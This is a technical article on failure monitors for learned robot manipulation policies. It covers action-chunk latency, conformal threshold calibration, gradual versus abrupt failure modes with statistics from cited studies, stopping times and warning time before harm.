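# Gradual and abrupt failures of learned robot policies: warning time and the choice of alarm score

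## What does a failure monitor for a learned robot policy do?

A failure monitor is a program that runs alongside a robot's control software and raises an alarm when the current attempt at a task is going wrong. Robots that learn their behaviour from examples need one because they fail in ways that nobody can list in advance. Some failures build up over many seconds, as when an arm stalls in front of a drawer, while others cause damage almost at once, as when a mug slips out of the gripper. A useful monitor raises the alarm in both cases early enough for someone to intervene.

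### The policy and its action chunks

A learned robot policy is a model that turns sensor readings into motions. For an arm that must put a mug in a drawer, the readings come from cameras that film the table and joint sensors that measure the arm's position. Engineers usually record people steering the robot through the task and train the policy to reproduce what they did. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large policy that also takes a written instruction, such as "put the mug in the drawer", so one model can attempt many tasks. A rollout is one attempt at a task, from the start to success or the time limit.

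VLAs succeed much less often on tasks they were not trained on. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) cites success rates of 80 to 90% on familiar tasks and 30 to 60% on new ones.

Each run of the policy's network, called an inference, produces an action chunk, which is a short sequence of future actions. The robot carries out the first part of the chunk, often about half, and then the next inference replaces the rest.

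Speed is one reason for this. A typical controller needs a new command every 20 milliseconds, but π0, a VLA with 3 billion parameters, takes 46 milliseconds on a fast graphics card just to process its inputs (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025, *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*). *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) puts the time for generating a whole chunk at 76 milliseconds, and a larger model, OpenVLA, takes at least 321 milliseconds even after work to speed it up.

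Longer chunks also keep the robot's motion steady. Human demonstrations contain several ways of doing the same thing, such as reaching for the mug from the left or from the right, and a policy that replans too often can jerk between them. So chunks stay fairly long even where the hardware could replan more often. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports simulation tests in which one policy call took 54 milliseconds, but each chunk kept the robot moving for 400 milliseconds.

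Executing actions in chunks slows the robot's reactions. If the mug slips just after the cameras have sent their images to the policy, the slip cannot affect the robot's motion until the next inference has started and finished. *FASTER* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the range of reaction times. If the robot pauses during inference, its reaction time is between L and 2L + E, where L is the inference time and E is the time to execute the used part of a chunk. Many systems avoid the pause. In the scheme that *Same Path, Less Time* (2026) describes, the robot keeps moving and the new chunk arrives several control steps later. The reaction time is then between L and L + E. If L is 54 milliseconds and E is 400, it ranges from 54 to 454 milliseconds and averages 254.

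A monitor that takes its input from the policy gets new input only once per action chunk, however fast the monitor itself runs.

### From signals to an alarm

At each inference the monitor takes in one or more signals and computes a failure score, a number that is higher when failure is more likely. It compares the score with a threshold. If the score is too high, the monitor raises an alarm, and the robot stops, tries again or calls for help. The usual signals are these:

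- Actions: Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ActProbe*, measure how far successive chunks disagree where they overlap, and how large the commanded motions are.
- Internal activations: Gu and colleagues feed numbers from the VLA's last layer into a small network trained on successful and failed rollouts.
- Images: Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, present a monitor called Sentinel, which sends camera video to a vision-language model and asks whether the robot is making progress.
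- Forces: touch and force sensors register contact and grip, which a camera may miss.

These signals take very different amounts of time to compute. The small network of Podolinsky and colleagues, which also uses internal activations, adds 0.12 milliseconds to a policy step. The vision-language model in Sentinel took an average of 14 seconds to produce an output, long enough for a robot to execute 35 400-millisecond action chunks.

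The score need not be a probability. Huang and colleagues compute one, between 0 and 1, and compare the highest value so far with the threshold. Sentinel's action score is a running sum of the disagreements between successive chunks, so it can only grow. One version of the monitor in *SAFE* also adds up its outputs, so its score at step 30 can be anything up to 30. The threshold has to come from data because a score of 3 might be alarming in one monitor, ordinary in another and impossible in a third.

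There has been less research on what happens after the alarm. Podolinsky and colleagues show a simulated arm about to put a bowl in the wrong compartment of a dish drainer. The alarm comes before the drop, the system pauses the policy and moves the gripper towards the correct side, and the policy then finishes the task. The demonstration is encouraging, but the researchers built such corrections by hand and did not measure how often the corrections work.

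### Setting the threshold from successful rollouts

Many monitors set their threshold by conformal calibration, which uses only the ranked scores of successful rollouts, because failures are hard to collect. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) point out in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* that provoking failures endangers the robot and its surroundings, and that the range of possible failures is too wide to cover. This makes it hard to gather enough failures to find the score that best separates them from successes. Successful rollouts are easier to get because ordinary testing before deployment produces them.

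Suppose the engineers have 50 successful mug rollouts that they did not use to train the monitor. They run the monitor on each rollout and record its highest score, because a successful rollout triggers a false alarm exactly when its highest score crosses the threshold. Limiting the false-alarm rate at each step separately would not be enough. If every step had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, about 92% of successful 50-step rollouts would have at least one.

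The engineers then sort the 50 maxima from lowest to highest. For n successful rollouts and a target false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the k-th smallest maximum, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. With 50 rollouts and a 5% target, 51 × 0.95 = 48.45, so k is 49. The threshold is the 49th smallest maximum, which is also the second largest.

This works because the maximum of a new successful rollout is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking (ignoring ties), provided nothing sets that rollout apart from the other 50. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top two places. The chance of that is 2/51, or 3.9%, which meets the target. If the engineers had chosen the 48th smallest maximum, any of the top three places would have triggered an alarm, and the chance would have been 3/51, or 5.9%. This holds however the scores are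 distributed.

The same procedure applies to Sentinel's running sum, because the sum's maximum is its final value. Other monitors, including *SAFE*, calibrate a threshold that varies during the rollout.

The recipe needs at least 19 successes for a 5% target. With fewer, k is larger than n, so no finite threshold qualifies and the monitor never raises an alarm. Podolinsky and colleagues had this problem on their real robot, where each run left only 12 to 14 successes for calibration, so the lowest usable target was about 7%.

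The 3.9% is also an average over all the sets of 50 rollouts that the engineers might have collected. The true false-alarm rate for a particular set exceeds 5% whenever no more than one of its 50 maxima falls in the top 5% of what the policy would produce in the long run. For independent rollouts, that happens with about 28% of calibration sets. Similarly, Podolinsky and colleagues found that on fresh rollouts of familiar tasks, calibration on the maximum score met its false-alarm target in only 57 to 71% of their runs. Their test sets were small, so some of those misses may be noise.

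### What the guarantee assumes and leaves out

The precise form of "nothing sets it apart" is what statisticians call exchangeability, which means that swapping calibration and test rollouts would not change their joint distribution. The assumption is reasonable if the arm keeps handling the same kinds of mugs at the same drawer with the same version of the policy. It fails if the owner buys taller mugs or moves the robot to a darker kitchen. It also fails if the engineers calibrate on the rollouts that trained the monitor, because scores on those tend to be lower than on new ones.

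This is a serious restriction for a VLA, because the appeal of such a model is that it can attempt new tasks. *SAFECAST* (2026) notes that existing methods generally calibrate their thresholds under the original, unshifted conditions. Podolinsky and colleagues measured false alarm rates on tasks absent from the calibration set and found that they averaged 37% when the target was 20%, and 57% when the target was 30%.

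Even when exchangeability holds, calibration on successes gives no guarantee about missed failures. A monitor that ignored the robot and drew one random number per rollout could still be calibrated to keep false alarms below 5%, and it would flag about 4% of failures by chance. Römer and colleagues note that their guarantee covers only the recognition of successes, and that a guarantee about failures would need data on failures. Tests on failed rollouts are needed to show whether the score detects failures. Podolinsky and colleagues also had a guarantee only for the false-alarm rate. In their runs with a 10% target, the monitor raised false alarms in 9% of successful rollouts on familiar tasks and gave timely alarms in 53% of failed ones.

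A monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate can still be wrong in almost half of its alarms. Suppose the arm makes 1,000 attempts, 100 of them fail, and the monitor catches half of the failures. That makes 50 correct alarms. The 900 successes add 45 false ones, so only about 53% of the alarms are correct. Gu and colleagues write that a score above the threshold allows one to declare a failure with "nominal confidence" 1 − α, which is easy to misread as a 95% chance that the alarm is right when α is 5%.

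### Onset, alarm and harm

A correct alarm must come early enough to be useful. Suppose the gripper closes on the rim of the mug six seconds into a rollout and holds it at a bad angle. The failure onset is at six seconds, when the mistake that leads to the failure becomes apparent. The alarm comes at 7.2 seconds. At 9 seconds the mug slips out and breaks on the floor, which is the harm that an intervention should have prevented.

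The detection delay is the time from onset to alarm, here 1.2 seconds, and the lead time is the time from alarm to harm, here 1.8 seconds. They add up to the time from onset to harm, so each extra second of delay shortens the lead time by a second. An alarm can also come before the onset, for example if the approach to the mug already looks unusual. An alarm at 5.5 seconds would have a detection delay of −0.5 seconds and a lead time of 3.5 seconds. An alarm after the mug has broken has a negative lead time and can only limit further damage.

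Some failures contain no single mistake. If the arm hovers in front of the closed drawer, the failure's onset is the time when a human would take over, and the harm may be only a lost attempt.

Many evaluations don't account for when the failure begins. Römer and colleagues, for instance, measure detection time from the start of the rollout as a fraction of the maximum length, and their monitor averages 0.30 on the failures it catches. In a task with a 60-second limit, that would be an alarm at 18 seconds, which could be well before or well after the robot drops the mug. Podolinsky and colleagues instead mark the onset of failure in every failed rollout and report the early detection rate, which is the share of failed rollouts with an alarm at or before the onset.

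## Which failures are gradual, which are abrupt, and how common is each?

A gradual failure builds up over many steps of a rollout, while an abrupt failure happens within one or a few. Stalls, loops and growing position error usually count as gradual, and collisions, drops and erratic motion as abrupt. But in a recent set of 1,791 failed rollouts, most fit neither group neatly. The speed of a failure is also a poor guide to its danger.

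### What each kind looks like

In a stall, a robot arm that must put a mug in a drawer might stop a few centimetres short of the drawer handle and stay there. Each new action chunk commands almost no motion, so the next camera images look like the last ones, and the policy tends to output much the same chunk again.

In a loop, the arm keeps moving but makes no progress on the task. For example, the gripper closes beside the mug, rises empty, returns along the same path and closes beside the mug again.

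Growing position error is harder to spot. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) describes it as drift, in which errors in perception or in tracking the robot's state add up over a long task until the robot leaves its intended path. Drift often begins after the robot has completed part of the task, and it is common when something blocks the camera's view. For example, the arm may pick up the mug correctly but then carry it three centimetres too far to the left while its elbow hides the drawer.

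A single misjudgement can cause a collision. In *LaST0* (2026), a two-armed robot was stacking plates when its policy got the height and position of the second plate wrong. The plate struck the first one and pushed it out of place.

A robot drops an object when its gripper opens too early or loses its hold. An object in free fall covers 5 centimetres in about a tenth of a second. By then the robot may still have most of a 400-millisecond action chunk left.

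Motion becomes erratic when a policy switches between plans. If a kettle is in the way, the policy may steer left of it in one action chunk and right of it in the next, and the arm may hit it.

### Sentinel's two categories

Agia and colleagues built their monitor, Sentinel, around a similar division. In an erratic failure, successive action chunks are inconsistent with each other, as in the kettle example. In a task progression failure, the chunks are consistent but the robot gets no closer to finishing the task. It may stall, drift off course or put the mug in the wrong place.

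Agia and colleagues split failures this way mainly because some are more urgent than others. Erratic behaviour can knock things over, endanger people or leave the robot in a state that is hard to reset, so they want to catch it as quickly as possible. They argue that a lack of progress needs no immediate intervention and that a monitor has to watch for longer to recognise it, so they can leave that job to the slow vision-language model.

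The split also makes the monitor easy to build. Agia and colleagues define one category as all failures outside the other, so two specialised detectors running side by side should cover both. The robot stops if either one raises an alarm.

The categories differ in how consistent the policy's plans are, not in how fast the failure happens. In one of the simulated tasks, two robots must cover an object with a cloth, and the policy tends to let go of the cloth too soon. The drop takes only a moment, but Agia and colleagues use it as an example of a task progression failure because the policy acts consistently and the mistake only becomes clear over a longer stretch of video. In another task, the robots must close a box, and the typical erratic failure is a collision with the box or its lids. When a real robot pushes a chair under a table, the erratic failure is that the chair turns away to one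 side.

Agia and colleagues acknowledge that their two categories, erratic failures and task progression failures, may not be exhaustive, and suggest adding others or subdividing these. The second category is the complement of the first, so together they cover every failure on paper, but the division assumes that nothing in the second is urgent. A policy could carry a full mug smoothly and consistently into the side of a cabinet. Because its plans would never contradict each other, detecting the failure would fall to the slow detector, which would respond only after the coffee had spilled. Agia's dissertation, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), still presents erratic and task progression failures as the two types to detect.

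### Speed and severity

How fast a failure develops is separate from how much harm it does. Severe and mild failures both occur at either speed, although the usual contrast treats the fast ones as the dangerous ones.

| | Little harm | Serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual | The arm hovers in front of the drawer until time runs out | Position error grows until the arm drives the mug into the cabinet |
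| Abrupt | The gripper closes beside the mug and comes up empty | The mug slips out of the gripper and breaks |

A missed grasp happens quickly, and the robot can normally try again. How much harm it does depends on what is nearby. Podolinsky and colleagues show a real rollout in which a gripper missed a mushroom and hit the table. That impact might break a laptop, although a wooden table will withstand it.

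A monitor is most useful for failures that develop slowly and cause serious harm, because there is time to stop the robot. *FailSafe* (2025), which creates failures by deliberately disturbing the robot, allows for cases where the task fails several steps after the original error.

A drop can begin slowly. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) checks simulated rollouts for a held object that has slid 2 centimetres down in the gripper, and treats this as evidence of a slipping grasp before an obvious drop. If a mug takes two seconds to slide that far, the slip that causes the failure is gradual and only the fall is abrupt.

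The reverse is true of stalls. *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (Rasouli, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the category "abrupt termination" for failures in which the robot halts in the middle of a task. The halt begins at a particular moment, but at that moment it looks just like a pause, and it becomes a failure only if the robot doesn't move again.

Erratic motion is the hardest failure to classify as gradual or abrupt because it can be either. A single jerk that knocks over a glass is abrupt. But jitter can last the whole rollout, with each chunk disagreeing only slightly more than usual with the one before it. This is gradual by the definition above, since no single step causes the failure. Agia and colleagues cite jitter as a reason for summing the disagreements over the rollout.

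Podolinsky and colleagues classify the same motion differently, grouping oscillation with hovering and freezing. An arm that trembles in front of the drawer would therefore be an urgent case for Sentinel's fast detector but count as "stuck" in their data. It makes more sense to treat a jerk as abrupt and jitter as gradual.

### How often each kind occurs

Podolinsky and colleagues offer the most useful count because they assign every failed rollout to one of ten modes. They tested two VLAs, Physical Intelligence's π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T-N1.7. The simulated rollouts come from LIBERO-10, a set of ten tabletop tasks, and LIBERO-X, a larger benchmark whose tasks differ from the training conditions in progressively larger steps. The real rollouts come from a single arm performing eight tasks, such as closing a drawer or putting a mushroom on a plate. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a vision-language model,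 labeled the failures from the videos.

The percentages below are shares of the failed rollouts in each dataset.

| Mode | What it covers | π0.5, LIBERO-10 | GR00T, LIBERO-10 | GR00T, LIBERO-X | GR00T, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck or no progress | Looping, oscillating, hovering, freezing | 24.5% | 30.2% | 14.1% | 12.2% |
| Timeout | Purposeful but too slow | 2.7% | 1.2% | 0.2% | 1.6% |
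| Object displacement | Knocking over, pushing away or dropping an object | 18.2% | 17.8% | 10.8% | 9.4% |
| Grasp failure | Never getting a secure hold on the right object | 17.3% | 13.0% | 9.0% | 56.7% |
| Placement or insertion failure | Right object and destination, wrong final pose | 13.6% | 16.0% | 9.9% | 11.4% |
| Open or close failure | Right container, left in the wrong state | 7.3% | 9.5% | 4.7% | 7.5% |
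| Wrong target | Right object, wrong destination | 13.6% | 8.9% | 12.3% | 0.0% |
| Wrong object | Acting on something the task did not specify | 0.0% | 1.8% | 37.0% | 1.2% |
| Press failure | Right button or knob, no effect | 2.7% | 1.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Other | | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Failed rollouts / all rollouts | | 110 / 500 | 169 / 500 | 1,258 / 2,180 | 254 / 399 |

The clearly gradual modes are "stuck or no progress" and timeout, which together make up 14 to 31% of failures. Object displacement, at 9 to 18%, is the closest to an abrupt mode, although a robot can also push an object away slowly. Getting stuck was more common than displacing an object in all four datasets, but in the smallest dataset the difference was only 27 rollouts to 20.

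That leaves 51 to 77% of failures in modes that fit neither description well. Grasp failures are the largest group on the real arm. The label covers both a robot that misses once and carries on with an empty gripper, which is an abrupt mistake, and one that keeps missing until time runs out, which is a loop.

In wrong-object errors, the largest group on LIBERO-X, the arm moves smoothly and purposefully towards the wrong object. Sentinel's definitions would make this a task progression failure, but the error doesn't build up over time, because the rollout is wrong from the moment the arm starts moving. The harm depends on what the robot picks up, since a knife is more dangerous than a spoon.

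Differences in the percentage of failures that are stalls or drops mostly reflect how often the robots failed in other ways. The share of rollouts that failed ranges from 22% for π0.5 to 64% on the real arm. As a share of all rollouts, including successful ones, "stuck or no progress" stays between 5 and 10%, and object displacement between 4 and 6%. The rates of other failures vary more. Grasp failures ended 36% of all rollouts on the real arm, and wrong-object errors ended 21% of all rollouts on LIBERO-X. Stuck robots account for 30% of GR00T's failures on LIBERO-10 but 12% of failures on the real arm, mostly because the real arm failed so often at grasping.

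Part of this reflects the choice of tasks. At least five of the eight real tasks require the arm to pick something up. The LIBERO-10 tests added obstacles that hid part of the scene from the main camera in half of the rollouts, because the policies rarely failed without them. A robot with different tasks and a clear view could have a very different mix of failures, so these figures can't be taken as rates for robots in homes or factories.

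### Collisions, drops and unsafe contact

The table shows how tasks fail, but its ten modes do not include collisions, so it does not measure hazard. If the arm knocks over a glass, the rollout may be labeled object displacement. If the gripper hits the table beside the mushroom, the label is grasp failure. Because each failed rollout gets only one label, an arm that scrapes along a cabinet before putting the mug down badly may be recorded only as a placement failure.

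*Guardian* (2025), which trains a vision-language model to recognise failures, also reports no results for collisions. Its results cover robots that make no progress, grasp imprecisely, fail to close the gripper, handle the wrong object or leave an object in the wrong place.

Rasouli and colleagues do give collisions a category. Eight robotics experts reviewed 500 videos of a VLA doing simulated household chores from the BEHAVIOR-1K benchmark, with ten attempts at each of 50 tasks. The policy had won the benchmark's 2025 challenge. The experts looked for the cause of every missed sub-goal, so one rollout could contribute several errors. When each type of error was counted once per task, grasp failures were the most common, but collisions also occurred often. In almost every collision, the robot hit something it was not handling at the time, such as the table where it had to put the plates.

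Rasouli and colleagues point out that some contact is harmless. A robot that takes something off a bed may touch the mattress, and in a crowded cupboard it may have to push things aside. They therefore count consequences, recording a violation if, for example, the robot drops a fragile object or moves a supporting object such as a chopping board by more than 10 centimetres. They reran the winning policy on 20 tasks and found an average of 0.53 violations per task involving objects the robot had to handle and 0.35 involving other objects. In 17 of the 20 tasks, the robot committed at least one violation involving an object it had to handle.

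Even these numbers probably understate how dangerous the policy's behaviour is. Its average score was only 26%, and many attempts ended early because the robot could not grasp an object or get into position. If the robot had got further in those attempts, it might have dropped objects, so a better policy could cause more harm.

Fan and colleagues found one pair of policies that fits this pattern. GR00T-N1.7's success rate was 24.8 percentage points higher than that of OpenVLA-7B, an older VLA, but it broke a safety limit in 28.0% of rollouts, compared with 22.6% for OpenVLA-7B. The pattern does not always hold, because the policy with the best safety record, VLA-Adapter, also succeeded in 97.6% of its attempts.

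Their benchmark uses measurements from the simulator, so no model has to judge a video. The limits cover contact force, tilt, slipping, joint torque, contact between parts of the arm and movement of bystander objects. A yes-or-no check would treat a contact of 201 newtons and one of 500 newtons alike if the limit is 200, so Fan and colleagues also score how far a rollout goes over. For a contact force F above 200 newtons, the severity is

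d = min(1, (F − 200) / 200)

A contact of 201 newtons scores 0.005, one of 300 newtons scores 0.5, and one of 400 newtons or more scores 1. The limits are proxies for danger. For example, the factor of two between 200 and 400 newtons comes from a standard for contact between robots and people, although the simulated scenes contain no people.

For a failure monitor, the most important result is that many unsafe rollouts succeed. Fifteen policies had success rates above 90% on LIBERO, but each broke a safety limit in 18 to 28% of its rollouts. VLA-Adapter broke a limit in 18.0% of its rollouts but failed the task in only 2.4%, so at least 15.6% were both successful and unsafe. A monitor that caught every task failure and nothing else would have missed at least 87% of VLA-Adapter's unsafe rollouts. In a set of simulated kitchen tasks, 38 to 56% of each policy's successful rollouts broke a limit.

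Some of those violations are trivial. Fan and colleagues count a bystander object as disturbed if it moves 5 millimetres, while Rasouli and colleagues allow 100 millimetres. Researchers using different thresholds could therefore disagree about whether anything unsafe happened in the same rollout.

There is more agreement on drops. *PACT* (2026) counts a free fall of more than 5 centimetres as a violation. *Don't Run with Scissors* (2025) sets a speed limit of 1.0 metre per second for handled objects, to catch those the robot drops or flings. The two rules are almost the same for a drop, since an object that falls 5 centimetres from rest reaches 0.99 metres per second.

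Other benchmarks try to measure damage directly. *ManiPhysicsBench* (2026) uses a physics solver to assess each grasp, and a rollout fails its preservation test after a single damaging grasp, even if the robot completes the task. *OopsieVerse* (2026) simulates damage in household scenes and found that GR00T consistently completed more tasks than it completed safely.

Adding a collision class to the labels that a vision-language model assigns from video would be easier, but the results might be unreliable. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) found that some answers default to "safe" unless the contact is visually unmistakable. The models were especially likely to miss contact between the robot and its surroundings when nothing visibly bent or gave way. Force measurements would be a better way to count collisions.

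Unsafe successes also complicate calibration. Engineers who set a threshold from successful rollouts normally define success by the outcome, such as a mug in the drawer. If the arm hit the cabinet in some of those rollouts, high scores from the impacts can raise the threshold, and the monitor may miss similar impacts later. An alarm during such a rollout would also count as false. The engineers could exclude these rollouts from the calibration set, but the false-alarm guarantee would then cover only safe successes, and someone would have to decide how large a nudge counts as unsafe, for example 5 millimetres or 10 centimetres.

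## How much time does each kind leave for intervention?

An abrupt failure can leave less than half a second between the first visible sign and the damage, while a stalled robot may have tens of seconds before its time runs out. A monitor can notice a stall late and still leave time to intervene, but it usually has to predict a drop or a collision. In tests on unfamiliar tasks, the better monitors raise the alarm before roughly a third of failures begin, unless engineers accept frequent false alarms. No published study appears to report how that share differs between gradual and abrupt failures.

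### The time budget

Several delays have to fit between the first usable signal and the harm. The robot waits for its next inference, the policy and the monitor compute their outputs, the alarm rule decides, and the arm comes to rest. An intervention works only if

wait + computation + decision + stopping ≤ time from signal to harm

*PREFAIL* (2026) predicts failures when a robot quickly lifts and places objects without gripping them. Its test uses the same deadline, requiring an alarm before the last moment when stopping can still prevent an irrecoverable failure.

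An arm moving at a constant 0.25 metres per second hits a cabinet 10 centimetres away after 0.4 seconds. In the LIBERO-X simulations of Podolinsky and colleagues, that is exactly one policy step, the interval between two inferences. On their real arm, a policy step lasts 120 milliseconds, so 0.4 seconds is about three steps.

If the danger first becomes visible at the 10-centimetre mark, the alarm comes between one policy call and one policy call plus a full policy step later. A call takes about 60 milliseconds on the real arm and 54 in simulation.

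The arm also needs time to stop. *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) reports that an industrial arm with a touch-sensitive skin took a median of 0.22 seconds to stop completely after detecting a contact. An arm that slows evenly from 0.25 metres per second over 0.22 seconds covers another 2.75 centimetres. Distances are easier to add up than times here, because the arm slows down as it stops.

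| | Simulated arm, 400 ms steps | Real arm, 120 ms steps |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the alarm | 54 to 454 ms | about 60 to 180 ms |
| Distance covered before the alarm | 1.4 to 11.4 cm | 1.5 to 4.5 cm |
| Distance covered while stopping | 2.75 cm | 2.75 cm |
| Total | 4.1 to 14.1 cm | 4.3 to 7.3 cm |

The real arm always stops in time, with at least 2.7 centimetres to spare. The simulated arm stops in time in 59% of cases, assuming the danger is equally likely to appear at any point in the step. In the worst case, it hits the cabinet before the monitor produces a score.

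A faster monitor would barely increase the time left for intervention. VLA-TuG, the small network of Podolinsky and colleagues, adds almost no time to a policy step. STAC, the part of Sentinel that measures disagreement between action chunks, takes 21 milliseconds, during which the arm moves half a centimetre. Shorter policy steps would save far more time, and an earlier signal would save the most. If a monitor could detect the collision from the policy's internal activations one second sooner, the arm would have another 25 centimetres in which to stop.

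The alarm rule can use up this margin. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) raise an alarm only after the score has stayed above the threshold for several frames in a row (three in their worked example), so that one noisy frame can't trigger it. With one score per policy step, a three-score rule adds two steps to the delay, which is 0.8 seconds for the simulated arm and 0.24 seconds for the real one. In that time the real arm would travel another 6 centimetres, so it would hit the cabinet even with the luckiest timing.

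Requiring two signals to agree can also delay the alarm. The monitor of Römer and colleagues normally waits until two scores, one for the camera images and one for the actions, have both crossed their thresholds. When a failure could endanger people or damage expensive items, they suggest raising the alarm as soon as either score crosses its threshold. This gives an earlier warning but causes more false alarms.

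### Stopping times and the safety distance around people

The 0.22 seconds is only one measurement, and stopping times depend on the robot, its speed and the kind of stop. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) summarises the stop categories in industrial standards. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately. Each joint then brakes as fast as it can, and the arm may leave its planned path. A category 1 stop brakes the arm under power and cuts the power once the arm has stopped. A category 2 stop leaves the power on.

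A category 2 stop looks like the natural choice for a failure monitor because the robot can resume immediately after a false alarm, but engineers can't always choose the stop category. One robot in that study allowed a category 0 stop only after a fault or a violated limit, and another didn't offer category 0 stops at all.

Cutting the power isn't necessarily the quickest way to stop either. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) assumes that the robot takes 400 milliseconds to stop after its power is cut. When a control loop held the robot in its last position instead, the average stopping times were below 85.8 milliseconds, the calculated worst-case time to a collision. These averages don't support the paper's conclusion that the robot is guaranteed to stop in time, because an average over 20 tests can be below the limit even if some stops took longer.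 Still, the difference matters for the arm near the cabinet, which, if it slowed evenly, would travel 5 centimetres in 400 milliseconds but only about 1 centimetre in 85.8.

Robot safety standards apply the same reasoning to people. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) quotes the definition of the protective separation distance, which is the "shortest permissible distance" between any hazardous moving part of the robot and any person in the shared workspace. The formula comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that work alongside people:

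S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

S_h is how far the person moves before the robot has stopped, S_r is how far the robot moves while its system reacts, and S_s is how far the robot moves while braking. C allows for a hand or arm that reaches into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it. Z_d and Z_r cover uncertainty about the positions of the person and the robot.

ISO (2025) has since moved most of the specification's requirements into the second part of ISO 10218, its main standard for industrial robots. That part has a binding annex on the separation distance.

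If a person walks towards the arm at 1.6 metres per second and only the policy's cameras can detect them, the arm has to react and stop before they reach it. The slowest reaction in the simulated setup takes 454 milliseconds and stopping takes another 220, so the person covers 1.08 metres in that time. The arm moves 11 centimetres while reacting and nearly 3 while braking, so the separation must be at least 1.2 metres before any allowance for C and the uncertainties. The same calculation with the real arm's shorter steps gives 0.7 metres. Slowing the arm down wouldn't reduce these distances much, because most of the distance is due to the person's movement.

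These distances protect people only if the system detects people almost every time. VLA-TuG gave a timely alarm in about half of failures on familiar tasks, so a robot near people needs a separate safety sensor, however good its failure monitor is. The standard is also written for industrial workplaces, where the public has little or no access and the operators are working adults, so it doesn't cover a kitchen with children.

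### Drops, slips and growing errors

A mug that falls from 20 centimetres lands after 0.2 seconds, which is half a policy step in the simulated setup. In simulation, the mug would land before the alarm went off in about 63% of cases. On the real arm, the alarm would always go off before the mug landed, by about 20 milliseconds in the worst case, but stopping the arm then wouldn't prevent the mug from hitting the floor.

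An alarm about a drop therefore has to come while the mug is still in the gripper. Suppose the mug starts to slide two seconds before it falls out, and the monitor needs half a second of sliding to tell the slip from noise. The wait and the policy call take up to 0.45 seconds, and lowering the mug 20 centimetres to the table at 0.25 metres per second takes another 0.8. The total is at most 1.75 seconds, so the robot has just enough time to set the mug down. If the mug slides out in one second, the robot is too late. Lowering the mug takes longer than stopping, so the time budget has to include the response that the robot will actually make.

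Growing position error also leaves limited time to intervene, depending on the clearance. If an arm starts 5 centimetres from the cabinet and drifts towards it at 1 centimetre per second, it will hit the cabinet in five seconds. If the monitor can't distinguish the first 2 centimetres of drift from normal variation, three seconds remain. Even at 400 milliseconds per policy step, that is more than seven steps, enough to check several scores before deciding.

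### When failures begin

Podolinsky and colleagues report the average and standard deviation of the onset time for each failure mode, in seconds from the start of the rollout. Gemini assigned the failure modes and marked the onsets, then reviewed a slowed clip to choose a single frame for each.

| Mode | π0.5, LIBERO-10 | GR00T, LIBERO-10 | GR00T, LIBERO-X | GR00T, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
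| Stuck or no progress | 10.3 ± 3.5 | 8.6 ± 3.7 | 15.5 ± 10.7 | 3.8 ± 3.0 |
| Object displacement | 11.9 ± 5.3 | 11.8 ± 6.7 | 15.1 ± 10.9 | 4.9 ± 2.3 |
| Grasp failure | 9.6 ± 5.4 | 8.6 ± 4.3 | 12.0 ± 9.7 | 4.7 ± 2.3 |
| Placement or insertion failure | 15.2 ± 4.2 | 12.9 ± 7.0 | 21.9 ± 10.2 | 8.3 ± 4.5 |
| Open or close failure | 12.6 ± 4.8 | 13.9 ± 3.1 | 18.7 ± 11.5 | 3.8 ± 1.7 |
| Wrong target | 6.8 ± 4.9 | 4.9 ± 4.4 | 14.3 ± 9.7 | none |
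| Wrong object | none | 5.3 ± 3.1 | 5.8 ± 7.2 | 2.0 ± 0.8 |
| Press failure | 4.4 ± 1.4 | 10.7 ± 4.8 | 26.8 ± 18.5 | none |
| Timeout (end of rollout) | 25.9 | 25.9 | 60.0 | 6.1 ± 1.1 |

On LIBERO-X, the average onset times of stalls and object displacements differ by only 0.4 seconds, which is small compared with the spread of nearly 11 seconds within each mode. Stalls, however, leave more time to intervene. A robot that gets stuck after 15.5 seconds has about 44 seconds left before the 60-second limit. If the monitor takes 10 seconds to detect the stall, about 34 seconds remain for another attempt. When the gripper knocks over a glass, most of the harm occurs at the onset, so only an earlier alarm can prevent it.

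The 44 seconds depend on the experimenters' choice of time limit. On LIBERO-10, where rollouts time out at 25.9 seconds, an average stall leaves 16 to 17 seconds. Sentinel's vision-language model takes 14 seconds per output, which would use nearly all of that time. It would leave 30 of the 44 seconds on LIBERO-X. The real rollouts seem to be even shorter, since the four that timed out ended after about 6 seconds.

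When a robot stalls, waiting to intervene usually just wastes time. But an arm that stalls while pressing a mug against the drawer front may crack the mug if nobody stops it. In that case, the time available for intervention ends when the damage occurs, which could be long before the time limit.

### How often the alarm comes before the onset

*AEGIS* (2026) claims that a robot policy rarely fails all at once, and that signs of the failure appear in its internal activations long before the crash. Agia writes that Sentinel, by contrast, aims to detect failures as they occur, not to predict them. If *AEGIS* is right about most failures, a good monitor should usually raise the alarm before the onset.

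Podolinsky and colleagues test this with the early detection rate, the share of failed rollouts whose first alarm comes at or before the onset. Lowering the threshold raises this rate but also causes more false alarms, so they summarise the trade-off in one number:

A = (1 / 0.4) ∫ TPR_early(FPR) dFPR, from FPR = 0 to FPR = 0.4

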